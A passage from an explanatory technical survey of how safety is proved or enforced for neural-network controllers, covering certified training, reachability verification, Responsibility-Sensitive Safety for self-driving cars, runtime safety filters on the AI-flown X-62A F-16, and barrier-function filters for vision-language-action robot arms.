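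*Certified training* addresses this by putting the verifier inside the training loop. The verifier computes its bounds with multiplications and additions, so the computer can work out how a small change in any network weight would move them. Training can then adjust the weights to raise the guaranteed worst case over a whole box, rather than the result at a sampled point. If a box's bound stays negative, the method cuts the box in two and continues training on the halves. Li and colleagues report that, for a drone model restricted to a vertical plane, networks trained this way were five times faster to verify than those from counterexample-guided training.

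Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a controller for a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, in this way. Their certificate proves *contraction*, meaning that any two flights under the same controller converge exponentially as long as they and the shortest path between them stay in the certified region. They began with a region one hundredth of the final width and enlarged it each time the bounds proved contraction throughout it, so the proof was already complete when the region reached full size.

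### What has been certified

The quadrotor model of Harapanahalli and colleagues has ten state variables. Along each axis, the certified region covers positions within 10 metres of the centre and speeds up to 5 metres per second. It also covers roll and pitch angles up to 22.5 degrees. Training and proof together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer.

Vertovec and colleagues verified barrier functions that had not been trained against the bounds. A barrier condition includes the rate at which h changes, so their method bounds the slope of the certificate network as well as its value. Their problem with the most state variables was a cart that balances a pole, which has four. The region covers cart speeds up to 3 metres per second and pole angles up to 30 degrees, and the cart must stay within 2 metres of the centre of its track. They compared their method with dReal, a solver that works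 with the exact nonlinear formulas. On one problem with two state variables, dReal took 635 seconds and their method took 1.7 seconds. On a drone problem with three, dReal ran out of time and their method took 25 seconds.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compute reachable sets over a limited time instead of training a certificate. Their program, CLIPPER, puts the dynamics and every run of the controller into one graph. It can split the range of possible states at any moment, whereas ordinary input splitting divides only the starting range. They tested it on twelve problems from an annual competition for closed-loop verification tools. Four of the specifications were false. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true ones, and no competing tool proved any that CLIPPER missed.

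| System | State variables | Verified network | Scope of the proof | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone near an obstacle (Vertovec and colleagues) | 3 | Certificate, 2 layers of 64 | All future time | 25 s |
| Cart and pole (Vertovec and colleagues) | 4 | Certificate, 2 layers of 64 | All future time | 36 min |
| Quadrotor (Harapanahalli and colleagues) | 10 | Controller and certificate, 2 layers of 32 each | Contraction within a region | 11 min, with training |
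| Adaptive cruise control (Akinwande and colleagues) | 6 | Controller, 5 layers of 20 | 5 s of driving | 0.5 s |
| Car-like robot (Akinwande and colleagues) | 4 | Controller, 1 layer of 500 | 10 s of driving | 79 s |
| Robot passing an obstacle (Akinwande and colleagues) | 4 | Controller, 2 layers of 64 | 6 s of driving | 14 min |
| Quadrotor (Akinwande and colleagues) | 12 | Controller, 3 layers of 64 | 5 s of flight | No tool succeeded |
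| Spacecraft docking (Akinwande and colleagues) | 4 | Controller, 2 layers of 256 | 40 s of flight | No tool succeeded |

The competition also includes a second controller for the robot passing an obstacle. It is the same size as the first, but its designers trained it to withstand deliberately disturbed inputs. CLIPPER verified it in under 2 minutes, compared with 14 minutes for the first, which again suggests that training affects how long a proof takes as much as size does.

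These networks have at most a few hundred units each. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues still called scalability the central obstacle and said that the best solvers could not yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous machines.

### Why the cost grows

The number of boxes grows with the number of state variables, much as the number of points in a grid does. Straight lines fit a curved function well only over a small region, and halving a box's width in every direction produces 4 pieces with two variables but 4,096 with twelve. Vertovec and colleagues used certificates with two layers of 64 units on several systems. The two systems with two variables needed 1,432 and 3,554 regions, the drone with three needed 25,446, and the cart and pole with four needed more than 3 million. The systems also differ in how curved their dynamics are, so only part of the increase comes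 from the extra variables.

The contraction proof has a similar limitation. Its last step checks a matrix whose entries are known only as ranges. With ten state variables, trying every combination of the ranges' endpoints would take 2¹⁰⁰ checks, about 10³⁰. Harapanahalli and colleagues use an older theorem that reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That many checks is manageable for a quadrotor, but the number doubles with each added state variable.

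The verifier's bounds are looser for a larger network, because each undecided unit leaves a gap between its two bounding lines and the weights of later layers can magnify that gap. Nath and colleagues found that larger controllers followed a path more accurately and had a smaller true reachable set, but the verifier computed a larger one. For a planning network with three hidden layers of 256 units, the computed set grew without limit even though the simulated paths stayed close together.

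However, the number of units alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The car-like robot's controller has 500, but only seven were undecided in CLIPPER's first pass. On all twelve competition problems, CLIPPER's rule for choosing cuts selected the state rather than a unit, because most of the slack came from the physics. The docking problem shows that few variables and simple physics do not guarantee success either. It has four state variables and linear dynamics, but its controller has 512 units and the starting positions span 36 metres in each direction.

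Error also builds up over time. The method that needs the least computation encloses all possible states in a box after each step and starts the next step from that box. Suppose the possible positions form a square and each step rotates it by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the rotated square has sides 1.41 times as long. After ten steps the sides are 32 times too long, although the true set has not grown. CLIPPER avoids much of this error by keeping formulas that link later states to the starting state, but the graph must then contain a copy of the controller for every step, which comes to 25,000 units for the car-like robot over 50 steps.

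Cutting the states partway through a run also helps. On two problems, Akinwande and colleagues found that it made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the starting range, with 96 pieces in both cases. The computation took 15 to 25% longer.

A controller that works from camera images needs a much larger network. Akinwande and colleagues tried CLIPPER on one such controller, an emergency braking system. Cai, Fan and Bak had earlier divided the system's range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Simulation and proof had left 3,868 of them undecided, and the verifier could not handle more than three control steps at a time. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of the undecided cells. A simple physical argument was enough for 1,105 of these, because drag would stop the car before it reached the obstacle even with no braking. Bounding the network settled only a few dozen cells, and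 2,752 remained undecided after 120 hours of computing on a powerful graphics processor.

### Leaving the planner unproved

The networks that plan a robot's route far exceed these limits. A modern planner may have millions of *parameters*, its adjustable numbers, and work from camera images or a written instruction. Nath and colleagues therefore leave the planner unverified and prove the safety of a much smaller network that follows its plans.

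Before the robot moves, the planner produces a route, which is a list of about a hundred future positions. Because the route is then fixed, the proof doesn't need to consider how the planner produced it. A *tracking controller*, with two layers of eight units in most of the tests, takes as input the gaps between the robot's current state and the next few points on the route, and steers to reduce them. The verifier combines this controller with the dynamics over the whole route and computes the reachable set for a range of starting states. If the set avoids every obstacle and ends inside the goal, the route is added to a library. Otherwise it is discarded and the planner produces another.

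When the robot starts, the planner proposes a new route, but the robot instead follows the most similar route in the library. A bad proposal can therefore lead only to a poor choice among safe routes. The robot loses some of the planner's flexibility, though less as the library grows.

The method worked for a quadrotor with twelve state variables over 5 seconds of flight past a spherical obstacle. The proof took 2,153 seconds. The competition quadrotor on which CLIPPER failed has the same number of variables and flight time, but its controller has 192 units instead of 16. Its proof must also cover a wide range of starting positions and speeds without a fixed route. Nath and colleagues found that their reachable sets grew out of control when they tried to cover a large starting range with one route, so they divide such a range into small cells and give each cell its own route.

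The gain in safety depends on the planner. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, one planner's routes were safe 78.5% of the time when the drone executed them directly, and 94.4% of the time with the tracking controller. Routes from the library were provably safe from every state in the starting range. For a wheeled robot, Nath and colleagues' planner was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial model that accepts images and text. With the tracking controller but no verification, only 8 of 50 trials (16%) were safe.

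The proof assumes that the obstacles are known. If they move, a program can check the stored reachable sets against the new positions. This check took about 0.12 seconds in one test. The proof covers only collisions and arrival at the stated goal, so it would not reveal that the planner had misread an instruction and chosen the wrong goal.

The quadrotor controller of Harapanahalli and colleagues needs no library. It can follow any route the drone is physically able to fly, because contraction pulls the actual flight towards the intended one. The guarantee holds only if the route stays far enough inside the certified region. The method does not enforce limits on the control inputs or prove that every flight starting in the region stays there. In a test with 100 random starting states, some flights left the region. The controller brought them back, but the proof did not cover them while they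 were outside.

### When the model is wrong

Every result in the table is a theorem about equations, so it may not hold for a real machine, just as the car's proof did not hold on a wet road. The remedy is again to prove safety for a range of parameter values.

Engineers add the unknown effect to the model as a *disturbance* w and state limits for it. In the toy example, the model becomes x′ = x − 0.5 + u + w. Without wind, the next height is between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, at least half a metre from the floor and ceiling. The room therefore stays forward invariant for any sequence of gusts that each move the drone by at most 0.5 metres, even if an adversary chooses them. A parcel that makes the drone sink 1.1 metres per step instead of 0.5 amounts to a constant w of −0.6, which is outside the limit. The loaded drone would hit the floor from a height of 1 metre, where the controller adds no climb.

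For a verifier such as α,β-CROWN, the disturbance is simply another input with its own range. Li and colleagues give a version of the Lyapunov condition for this case:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(state) + ψ(w).

In each step, V loses at least a fraction κ of its value and gains at most ψ(w), whose largest allowed value is ν. If ν/κ is at most ρ, the system cannot leave the set where V is at most ρ, because at that level the loss is at least as large as the gain. With κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.05, for example, ρ must be at least 0.5. But the proof no longer shows that the system settles exactly at its goal, only that it stays in a region around it.

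Researchers often leave disturbances out because each one adds inputs to the verification problem and larger ones enlarge the reachable sets. In the competition problems, the disturbance is zero for nearly every system. The car-like robot has one, but it changes the robot's acceleration by at most 0.0001. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about how these systems would handle wind, worn tyres or sensor noise. The competition problems also model motion in steps of 0.05 to 1 second, although a real machine moves continuously.

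Some models are themselves learned. Nath and colleagues trained a network on 2 million simulated movements of a wheeled robot and verified the tracking controller against that network instead of the physical equations. Verification took 52 seconds instead of 101, but such a proof applies to the real robot only if the disturbance limits also cover the learned model's errors. The emergency braking study also relies on a learned model, a second network that generates the camera images from the distance to the obstacle and four extra numbers, so the cells are proved safe only for images that this network can produce.

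Nath and colleagues' proof assumes that the limits on w are known. They mention that engineers can estimate these limits from data, but such an estimate is statistical, and the guarantee for the real machine is then no stronger than the estimate. When they ran their controller on a physical wheeled robot, the robot stayed inside the computed reachable set. This test result supports their model of that robot on that floor.

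## Safety rules around an unverified driver or pilot: self-driving cars and the AI-flown F-16

Nath and colleagues could leave their planner unproved because a small verified controller stood between it and the robot. Makers of self-driving cars and AI-flown aircraft have the same problem on a larger scale, because the program that drives or flies may be far too complex to verify. They usually use *runtime assurance*, in which the unverified program, called the *primary controller*, runs the machine. A much simpler program, which engineers can check thoroughly, monitors the state and overrides the primary controller when it is about to do something unsafe.

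The safety filter on the car approaching the wall is a form of runtime assurance that changes each command as little as possible. Another form, the *Simplex architecture*, gives a trusted backup controller full control of the machine when the monitor detects a violation. Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo (2024), of NASA, describe Simplex as an emerging way to bring AI into aircraft. NASA and the standards organisation ASTM have published guidelines on runtime assurance. Hobbs and colleagues say the extra layer should increase confidence in a machine, but caution that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

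The wall in the earlier example never moved. On a road, the safety of an action also depends on what other drivers do next, so the rule the monitor enforces has to include assumptions about them.

### Promising not to cause a collision

The best-known rule of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which comes from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) describe it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

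They wanted an alternative to proving safety by counting miles. They put the human record at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and argue that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. As with airliners, testing alone could not practically show this, because it would take at least 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and the count would have to restart after every change to the planning software. Simulation doesn't remove the problem, because a simulator may predict accidents accurately for one driving program, but the next version may make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator does not reproduce.

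A proof that the car will never be in a collision is also out of reach. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, with traffic on every side, cannot stop a neighbour from steering into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a weaker guarantee, that the car will never *cause* a collision. They take the idea from the legal duty of care, which requires people to act with reasonable care when they could harm others. RSS turns that duty into five rules:

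1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way if another driver fails to give it.
4. Be careful where the view is limited.
5. Avoid a collision whenever that is possible without causing another.

Each rule becomes a set of inequalities about positions, speeds and accelerations.

### The safe following distance

For the first rule, suppose one car follows another in a single lane and the front car suddenly brakes. The smallest safe gap depends on both speeds and on four limits:

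- ρ, the time the rear car takes to respond
- a, the hardest it might accelerate during that time
- b_r, the least braking it is sure to achieve afterwards
- b_f, the hardest braking it expects from the front car

In the worst case, the rear car is accelerating when the front car brakes. With a starting speed of v_r, it covers v_r ρ + ½aρ² before it responds, and by then its speed has risen to v_r + aρ. Its stopping distance from that speed is (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r), by the same formula as for the car and the wall. Meanwhile the front car, which started at v_f, travels only v_f²/(2b_f) before it stops. The gap must cover the difference:

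d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose two cars are travelling one behind the other at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² or less. In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.4 m while responding, reaches 21.5 m/s and needs another 57.8 m to stop, for a total of 68.2 m. The front car stops after 25 m, so the safe gap is 43.2 m. The two-second rule would give 40 m.

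The result depends heavily on the four limits, as changing one at a time shows.

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 63 m |
| Rear car does not accelerate while responding | 35 m |
| Rear car is sure to brake at 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| Front car might brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car might stop instantly | 68 m |

The formula compares only where the two cars come to rest, although the specification forbids contact at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify this by assuming that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the front car's hardest braking. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap is therefore at either the beginning or the end.

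RSS calls a gap smaller than d a *dangerous situation* and prescribes a *proper response*. During the response time ρ, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at a rate of at least b_r until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

The proof that this prevents collisions works by induction, starting from a moment when the gap is safe. The cars cannot touch without the gap first becoming dangerous, and when it does, the rear car does at least as well as in the worst case used to calculate d. It therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without a collision, and it moves off again only when the gap is safe. Each cycle begins and ends with a safe gap, so the proof covers a journey of any length.

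*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for following traffic with a machine-checked proof. It uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic, the formal language that Teuber and colleagues used for aircraft. It also translates the verified model into Python while preserving the proof, so that researchers can compare the model's behaviour with simulated cars.

### From one lane to a whole road

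Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a safe sideways gap the same way, from sideways speeds and accelerations. They add a small margin because no car holds a perfectly straight line. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars driving side by side are always too close lengthwise, but this is harmless while the sideways gap is safe. If that gap becomes unsafe, the proper response is to stop moving sideways towards the other car. If one car is behind the other and the lengthwise gap becomes unsafe, the proper response is to brake.

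RSS calculates a separate limit for each of a car's neighbours in traffic, and the car obeys the strictest one. This needs little computation, but it works only if the limits never contradict each other. For example, if the rules also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car would have to accelerate and brake at once if the car in front braked at the same time.

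The rules give one route priority at junctions, but drivers on that route must still watch for others. A car with a green light must brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to stop. The fifth rule applies when another driver has already broken the rules. For example, according to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, if an object suddenly appears ahead, the car must swerve into the next lane if it can do so without hitting something else, even when this breaks a rule about lane markings.

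Other assumptions apply to pedestrians. A person standing on a residential street might start walking in any direction, so the car must be able to stop outside a circle around them. With a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the circle has a radius of 50 centimetres. But if a pedestrian is waiting on the pavement at a red light, an approaching car may assume they will stay there. If they step out when the car is too close to stop, the car hits them but is not responsible under RSS, so the collision does not contradict the theorem.

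Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car followed the rules, there would be no collisions on roads where all lanes run in parallel. They extend the argument to junctions, pedestrians and blocked views. If other drivers break the rules, the proof shows only that a car that obeys them will not be at fault, provided its measurements and the assumed limits are correct.

### Criticisms and Mobileye's answers

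*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines those conditions in detail. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time and paid for the research.

The distance formula can miss a collision when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose a car follows a heavy lorry, both at 20 m/s. The car is sure to brake at 8 m/s² and the lorry can manage only 4 m/s², with the response time and acceleration as before. The car stops after 39 m and the lorry after 50 m, so the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the car speeds up during its half-second response time while the lorry slows down, which closes the gap by 0.9 m. The gap closes by another 1.5 m before the car's stronger brakes bring its speed down to the lorry's. If the car started less than 2.4 m behind, it would hit the lorry while both were still moving, even though its calculated stopping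 point is behind the lorry's.

This case violates the braking assumption in the original proof, so the theorem is still correct. But a programmer who used the formula without that assumption would have built an unsafe car. Koopman and colleagues give a corrected version that also checks the gap at the moment the two speeds are equal.

Their main concern is the choice of limits. Braking depends on tyres, brake temperature, water, ice, slope and bends. On a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for slowing it. The two cars can have different grip on the same stretch of road, because one may be on a cleared tyre track while the other is on ice beside it. Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe gap for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), using the worst value in each range. The figures below are in units of g, which is 9.8 m/s².

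| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 0.7 to 1.0 g | 41 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 0.7 to 1.0 g | 100 m |
| 0.1 to 0.3 g | 0.7 to 1.0 g | 338 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 0.7 to 1.0 g | 695 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g | 1 g or more | 727 m |

A car that assumes the first row loses its safety guarantee on ice, but always allowing for the last row would make it useless on a dry road in summer. Even 727 m would not be enough if both cars slid into an icy valley and the front one slid partway up the far side and back down into the other.

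Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed, and that a car that allowed for unlimited braking would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary. They answer that the assumed limits express what drivers may reasonably expect of one another, so regulators should set them, with different values for wet roads, ice and snow.

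Different values help only if the car uses the right ones for the current conditions. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small classes, such as "flat, dry motorway" or "hill with ice patches", each with its own limits and its own proof. A separate program would use temperature, maps and other evidence to estimate which class the car is in. When the car approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather, for example, the program would switch to a class that allows for ice before any sensor detects it. Engineers can prove the limits for each class, but the guarantee for the real car is only as reliable as the program's estimate of which class applies.

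Perception poses a similar problem because RSS takes the measured positions and speeds as correct. If the cameras miss a lorry, the rules will not keep the car a safe distance from it. Mobileye proposes validating perception separately, using statistics. At least two independent subsystems should detect each object, so that a dangerous error requires both to fail together. If each failed in one hour out of 32,000, and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate such a design. This calculation assumes that the subsystems fail independently, but thick fog or low sun could affect several sensors at once. Koopman and colleagues add that no amount of filtering can rule out an unlucky run of bad measurements.

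Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* claims that applying RSS to any driving program ensures that the car will never cause an accident. This claim leaves out the theorem's conditions. The paper also predicts that such cars would be responsible for a thousand times fewer accidents than human drivers. That forecast depends on perception, road conditions and other drivers, and the theorem provides no evidence for it.

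The engineering association IEEE adopted part of Mobileye's suggestion about common limits in its standard 2846, published in 2022. The standard, written by a committee that Weast chaired, lists the assumptions about other road users that any safety model for automated driving must include, such as how hard a car ahead might brake and how long another driver might take to respond. It does not set values for these assumptions, so two manufacturers can both comply while their cars keep very different distances from other vehicles.

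### What driverless taxi companies rely on

Companies that run driverless cars usually present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, described its approach in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). Waymo says it aims to show the absence of unreasonable risk, using evidence including hazard analysis, simulation, tests and monitoring of cars in service. A proof could support one step in such an argument, but the overall conclusion is a judgement based on many kinds of evidence.

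The most prominent public evidence on the safety of self-driving cars is statistical. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers on the same types of road in the same cities. Waymo's rate of injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo did not have a significantly higher rate for any of the eleven crash types they examined.

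This is consistent with the argument by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that statistics cannot establish safety, because their argument concerns fatal crashes. Injury crashes are common enough to compare after tens of millions of miles. But at the rate they use for human drivers, people would have had only about two fatal crashes in 56.7 million miles, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. The figures also combine several years of changing software, so they describe the service's record rather than the version now on the road.

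Crash statistics do have one clear advantage over the RSS proof, because they include everything the model leaves out. They count crashes caused by failing to detect a pedestrian, a patch of ice or a bad choice of limits, as well as crashes in which another driver was at fault.

Developers still use rule layers with *end-to-end* driving, in which one large network converts sensor data into a planned path. In January 2026 the chip company Nvidia presented a driving system for Mercedes-Benz cars in which a conventional safety program runs beside an end-to-end network. Waymo described a similar arrangement in December 2025, with an onboard layer that checks the paths its learned driver proposes. Such a layer can catch a bad path whatever produced it, as long as it has accurate information about the surroundings. If it shares cameras or object detectors with the network, one error can affect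 both.

The rules also cover only part of what a passenger wants. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing filters mainly check that the car will avoid collisions, stay within road boundaries and be able to carry out its next manoeuvre. A car could pass all of these checks and still follow an instruction that leaves it unable to finish its journey. The framework therefore also checks high-level commands to see whether the vehicle could still visit its required checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget.

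### The AI pilots of the X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School tests experimental flight software on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 fighter with heavily modified controls. In late 2022, the school and DARPA, the US military's research agency, began letting learned agents fly it. The agents had learned air combat in billions of simulated runs.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights of the AI-flown F-16 and more than 100,000 lines of changes to its flight-critical software. In 2023 the AI flew mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

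Simulation alone had not prepared the agents for a real aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulations that did not penalise it for overloading the airframe. The team added structural limits before the live flights. DARPA (2023) reported some differences between the simulated and real flights, but no major problems.

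The main protection was a system of *safety trips* that predates the AI by more than two decades. According to The Air Current, it monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. A safety filter would instead correct the AI's command. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every test as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

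The safety trips work because the experiments use only part of what an F-16 can do. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes this restricted range of flight conditions as a buffer that leaves a safety pilot room to recover the aircraft. The paper analyses a proposed test in which a neural network would join a formation with another aircraft. The plan had four layers of protection: a barrier-function filter, the safety trips, the restricted range and the pilot. It also excluded hazards that the software would otherwise have to handle, by allowing flights only in daylight and good weather, with no other traffic nearby apart from a camera aircraft.

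The safety pilots could disconnect the AI themselves at any time. Kohler reports that they never needed to during the dogfights, but a few dozen flights provide little evidence about rare failures. The safety trips have a longer record, going back to the late 1990s. Published descriptions of both safeguards cite testing and experience but contain no mathematical proof.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

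Standard F-16s carry another form of runtime assurance, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The U.S. Air Force required it to act only when necessary to prevent a ground collision, because pilots often fly low on purpose.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS then took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and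 12 aircraft.

This record is strong evidence, but not proof, that Auto GCAS works. The system may not have been what protected the AI flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the school's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, cited Auto GCAS as a forerunner of the AI work, but accounts of the flights emphasise the safety trips and pilots. In an earlier X-62A test of automatic formation flying, the equivalent system for mid-air collisions only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was responsible for avoiding the other aircraft.

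### A proved filter in flight

In September 2024, the Test Pilot School also flew a filter called Guardrails, which has a mathematical guarantee. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* and believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

An aircraft cannot make itself safe by stopping, as a car can, so Guardrails uses a level 180-degree turn as its evasive manoeuvre. The computer simulates the turn from the aircraft's present state and, as in the method of Ames and colleagues, takes the smallest margin to any limit during the turn. It also calculates a second value for whether the aircraft can complete the turn and so end up flying away from the boundary. The lower of the two values is h.

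Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × evasive command, where λ = e^(−βh).

The constant β sets how early the system intervenes. The pilot's command has 95% of the weight when βh is 3 and about half when βh is 0.7, and the evasive command has the rest. At h = 0, the evasive command has all the weight. In the model, the aircraft therefore cannot leave the safe set, because at the edge it is carrying out a manoeuvre that stays inside. Unlike the usual barrier-function filter, this method does not need the slope of h, which would take a great deal of computation to calculate for an aircraft.

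The model describes the aircraft with eight numbers: three angles, two horizontal coordinates, altitude, roll rate and load factor (the g-force on the pilot). It treats the aircraft as a single point, leaves out wind and assumes the controls respond to commands with a simple delay.

Pilots tried to break the limits in 14 tests over five flights. In one test, the system kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. In others, it turned the aircraft away from a forbidden area while the pilot tried to steer into it. The system never commanded a load factor outside the allowed range of 0.2 to 4 g, but the measured load exceeded that range by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the simple delay in the model. Singletary and colleagues suggest using a better model or adding a margin to the limit. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when a pilot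 kept pushing against an altitude limit, because the pilot still had partial control there.

These small violations show the gap between a model and the real machine. They did little harm because an extra fraction of a g has mild consequences and the filter could have used a stricter limit. An error of the same size in estimating braking distance could matter much more.

A human flew the aircraft in all of these tests, although the theorem would apply equally to an AI pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a barrier-function filter with a neural network as the pilot, but only in a detailed simulation of the X-62A. The AI dogfights and the Guardrails flights used the same aircraft, but neither combined a learned pilot with the proved filter.

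The Air Force has since moved closer to that combination. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that tests in April 2026 put an outside company's autonomous agent on the aircraft and tested enhanced safety rules meant to keep such agents within user-set limits. The announcement does not explain how the rules work or mention a proof. In a parallel set of flights, an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft, with 27 interceptions in eight flights according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts*.

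The aircraft also faces the perception problem of self-driving cars when it relies on live sensor data. Guardrails enforces limits on altitude, position and load factor, which the aircraft measures with its own instruments, but a rule about avoiding another aircraft would depend on detecting that aircraft correctly.

In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot remains in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can switch between human and AI control.

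## Robots that follow spoken instructions: a proved filter on an unproved model

Unlike the learned pilots of the X-62A, which each had one kind of job, a household robot is supposed to do whatever someone asks, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", in a room its makers have never seen. Many researchers now use *vision-language-action models* for this, which are networks that take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output robot movements. These networks are far too large to verify, so several groups have put a safety filter between the network and the arm. The filter works much like the one for the car and the wall, except that it gets the distance to the obstacle from other networks that recognise objects in camera images, and no proof covers those networks.

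### From images and words to movements

Developers usually start from a *vision-language model*, a model trained on large collections of images and text to answer questions about pictures. They then train it to imitate demonstrations in which a person steers a robot through a task. For an arm with a gripper, one movement typically consists of seven numbers: three for the gripper's change of position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it.

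*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of producing these numbers. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, divides the range of each number into bins and predicts the bins one after another, as a language model predicts tokens. Physical Intelligence's π models start from random numbers and adjust them repeatedly until they form a smooth movement. Most of the experiments below use one of these models, π0.5. According to *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), the standard version of π0.5 encodes the images and instruction as up to 968 vectors, then makes ten rounds of adjustments to produce a batch of ten movements, enough for half a second.

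The controllers that verifiers can handle have at most a few hundred units. The small vision-language-action model that Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) used for one of their robots in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* has about 256 million parameters. Image inputs are another obstacle. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. To state a theorem about such images, an engineer would have to define which ones show a glass in the arm's way, and supply dynamics that predict the next image from the arm's movement.

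### How AEGIS keeps an arm away from an obstacle

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, avoid both problems with a filter called AEGIS, which needs no retraining of the model it protects. It works in five steps:

1. A separate vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the one obstacle most likely to get in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. A detection network, GroundingDINO, draws a box around that object in the image.
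3. Depth measurements from two sides turn the pixels in the box into points in space. AEGIS removes background points, discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre and keeps the largest cluster.
4. AEGIS wraps these points in the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched or flattened sphere) that contains them. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the gripper.
5. Twenty times a second, a control barrier function corrects the movement that the vision-language-action model proposes.

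In the last step, h is the gap between the two ellipsoids, and the filter changes the proposed movement as little as possible to satisfy dh/dt ≥ −10h. A gripper heading straight for the obstacle at 0.2 m/s can continue unchanged until the gap is 2 cm. At 1 cm, the filter limits its approach to 0.1 m/s. Unlike the car's h, this one includes no stopping distance, because in the model the arm reaches any commanded velocity instantly. The calculation takes about a third of a millisecond.

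Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS in simulation on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they built. Each of its 16 tasks has two versions, one with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. With 50 episodes per version, the benchmark has 1,600 episodes. The baseline was π0.5 without a filter. A task counted as completed even if the arm hit the obstacle on the way.

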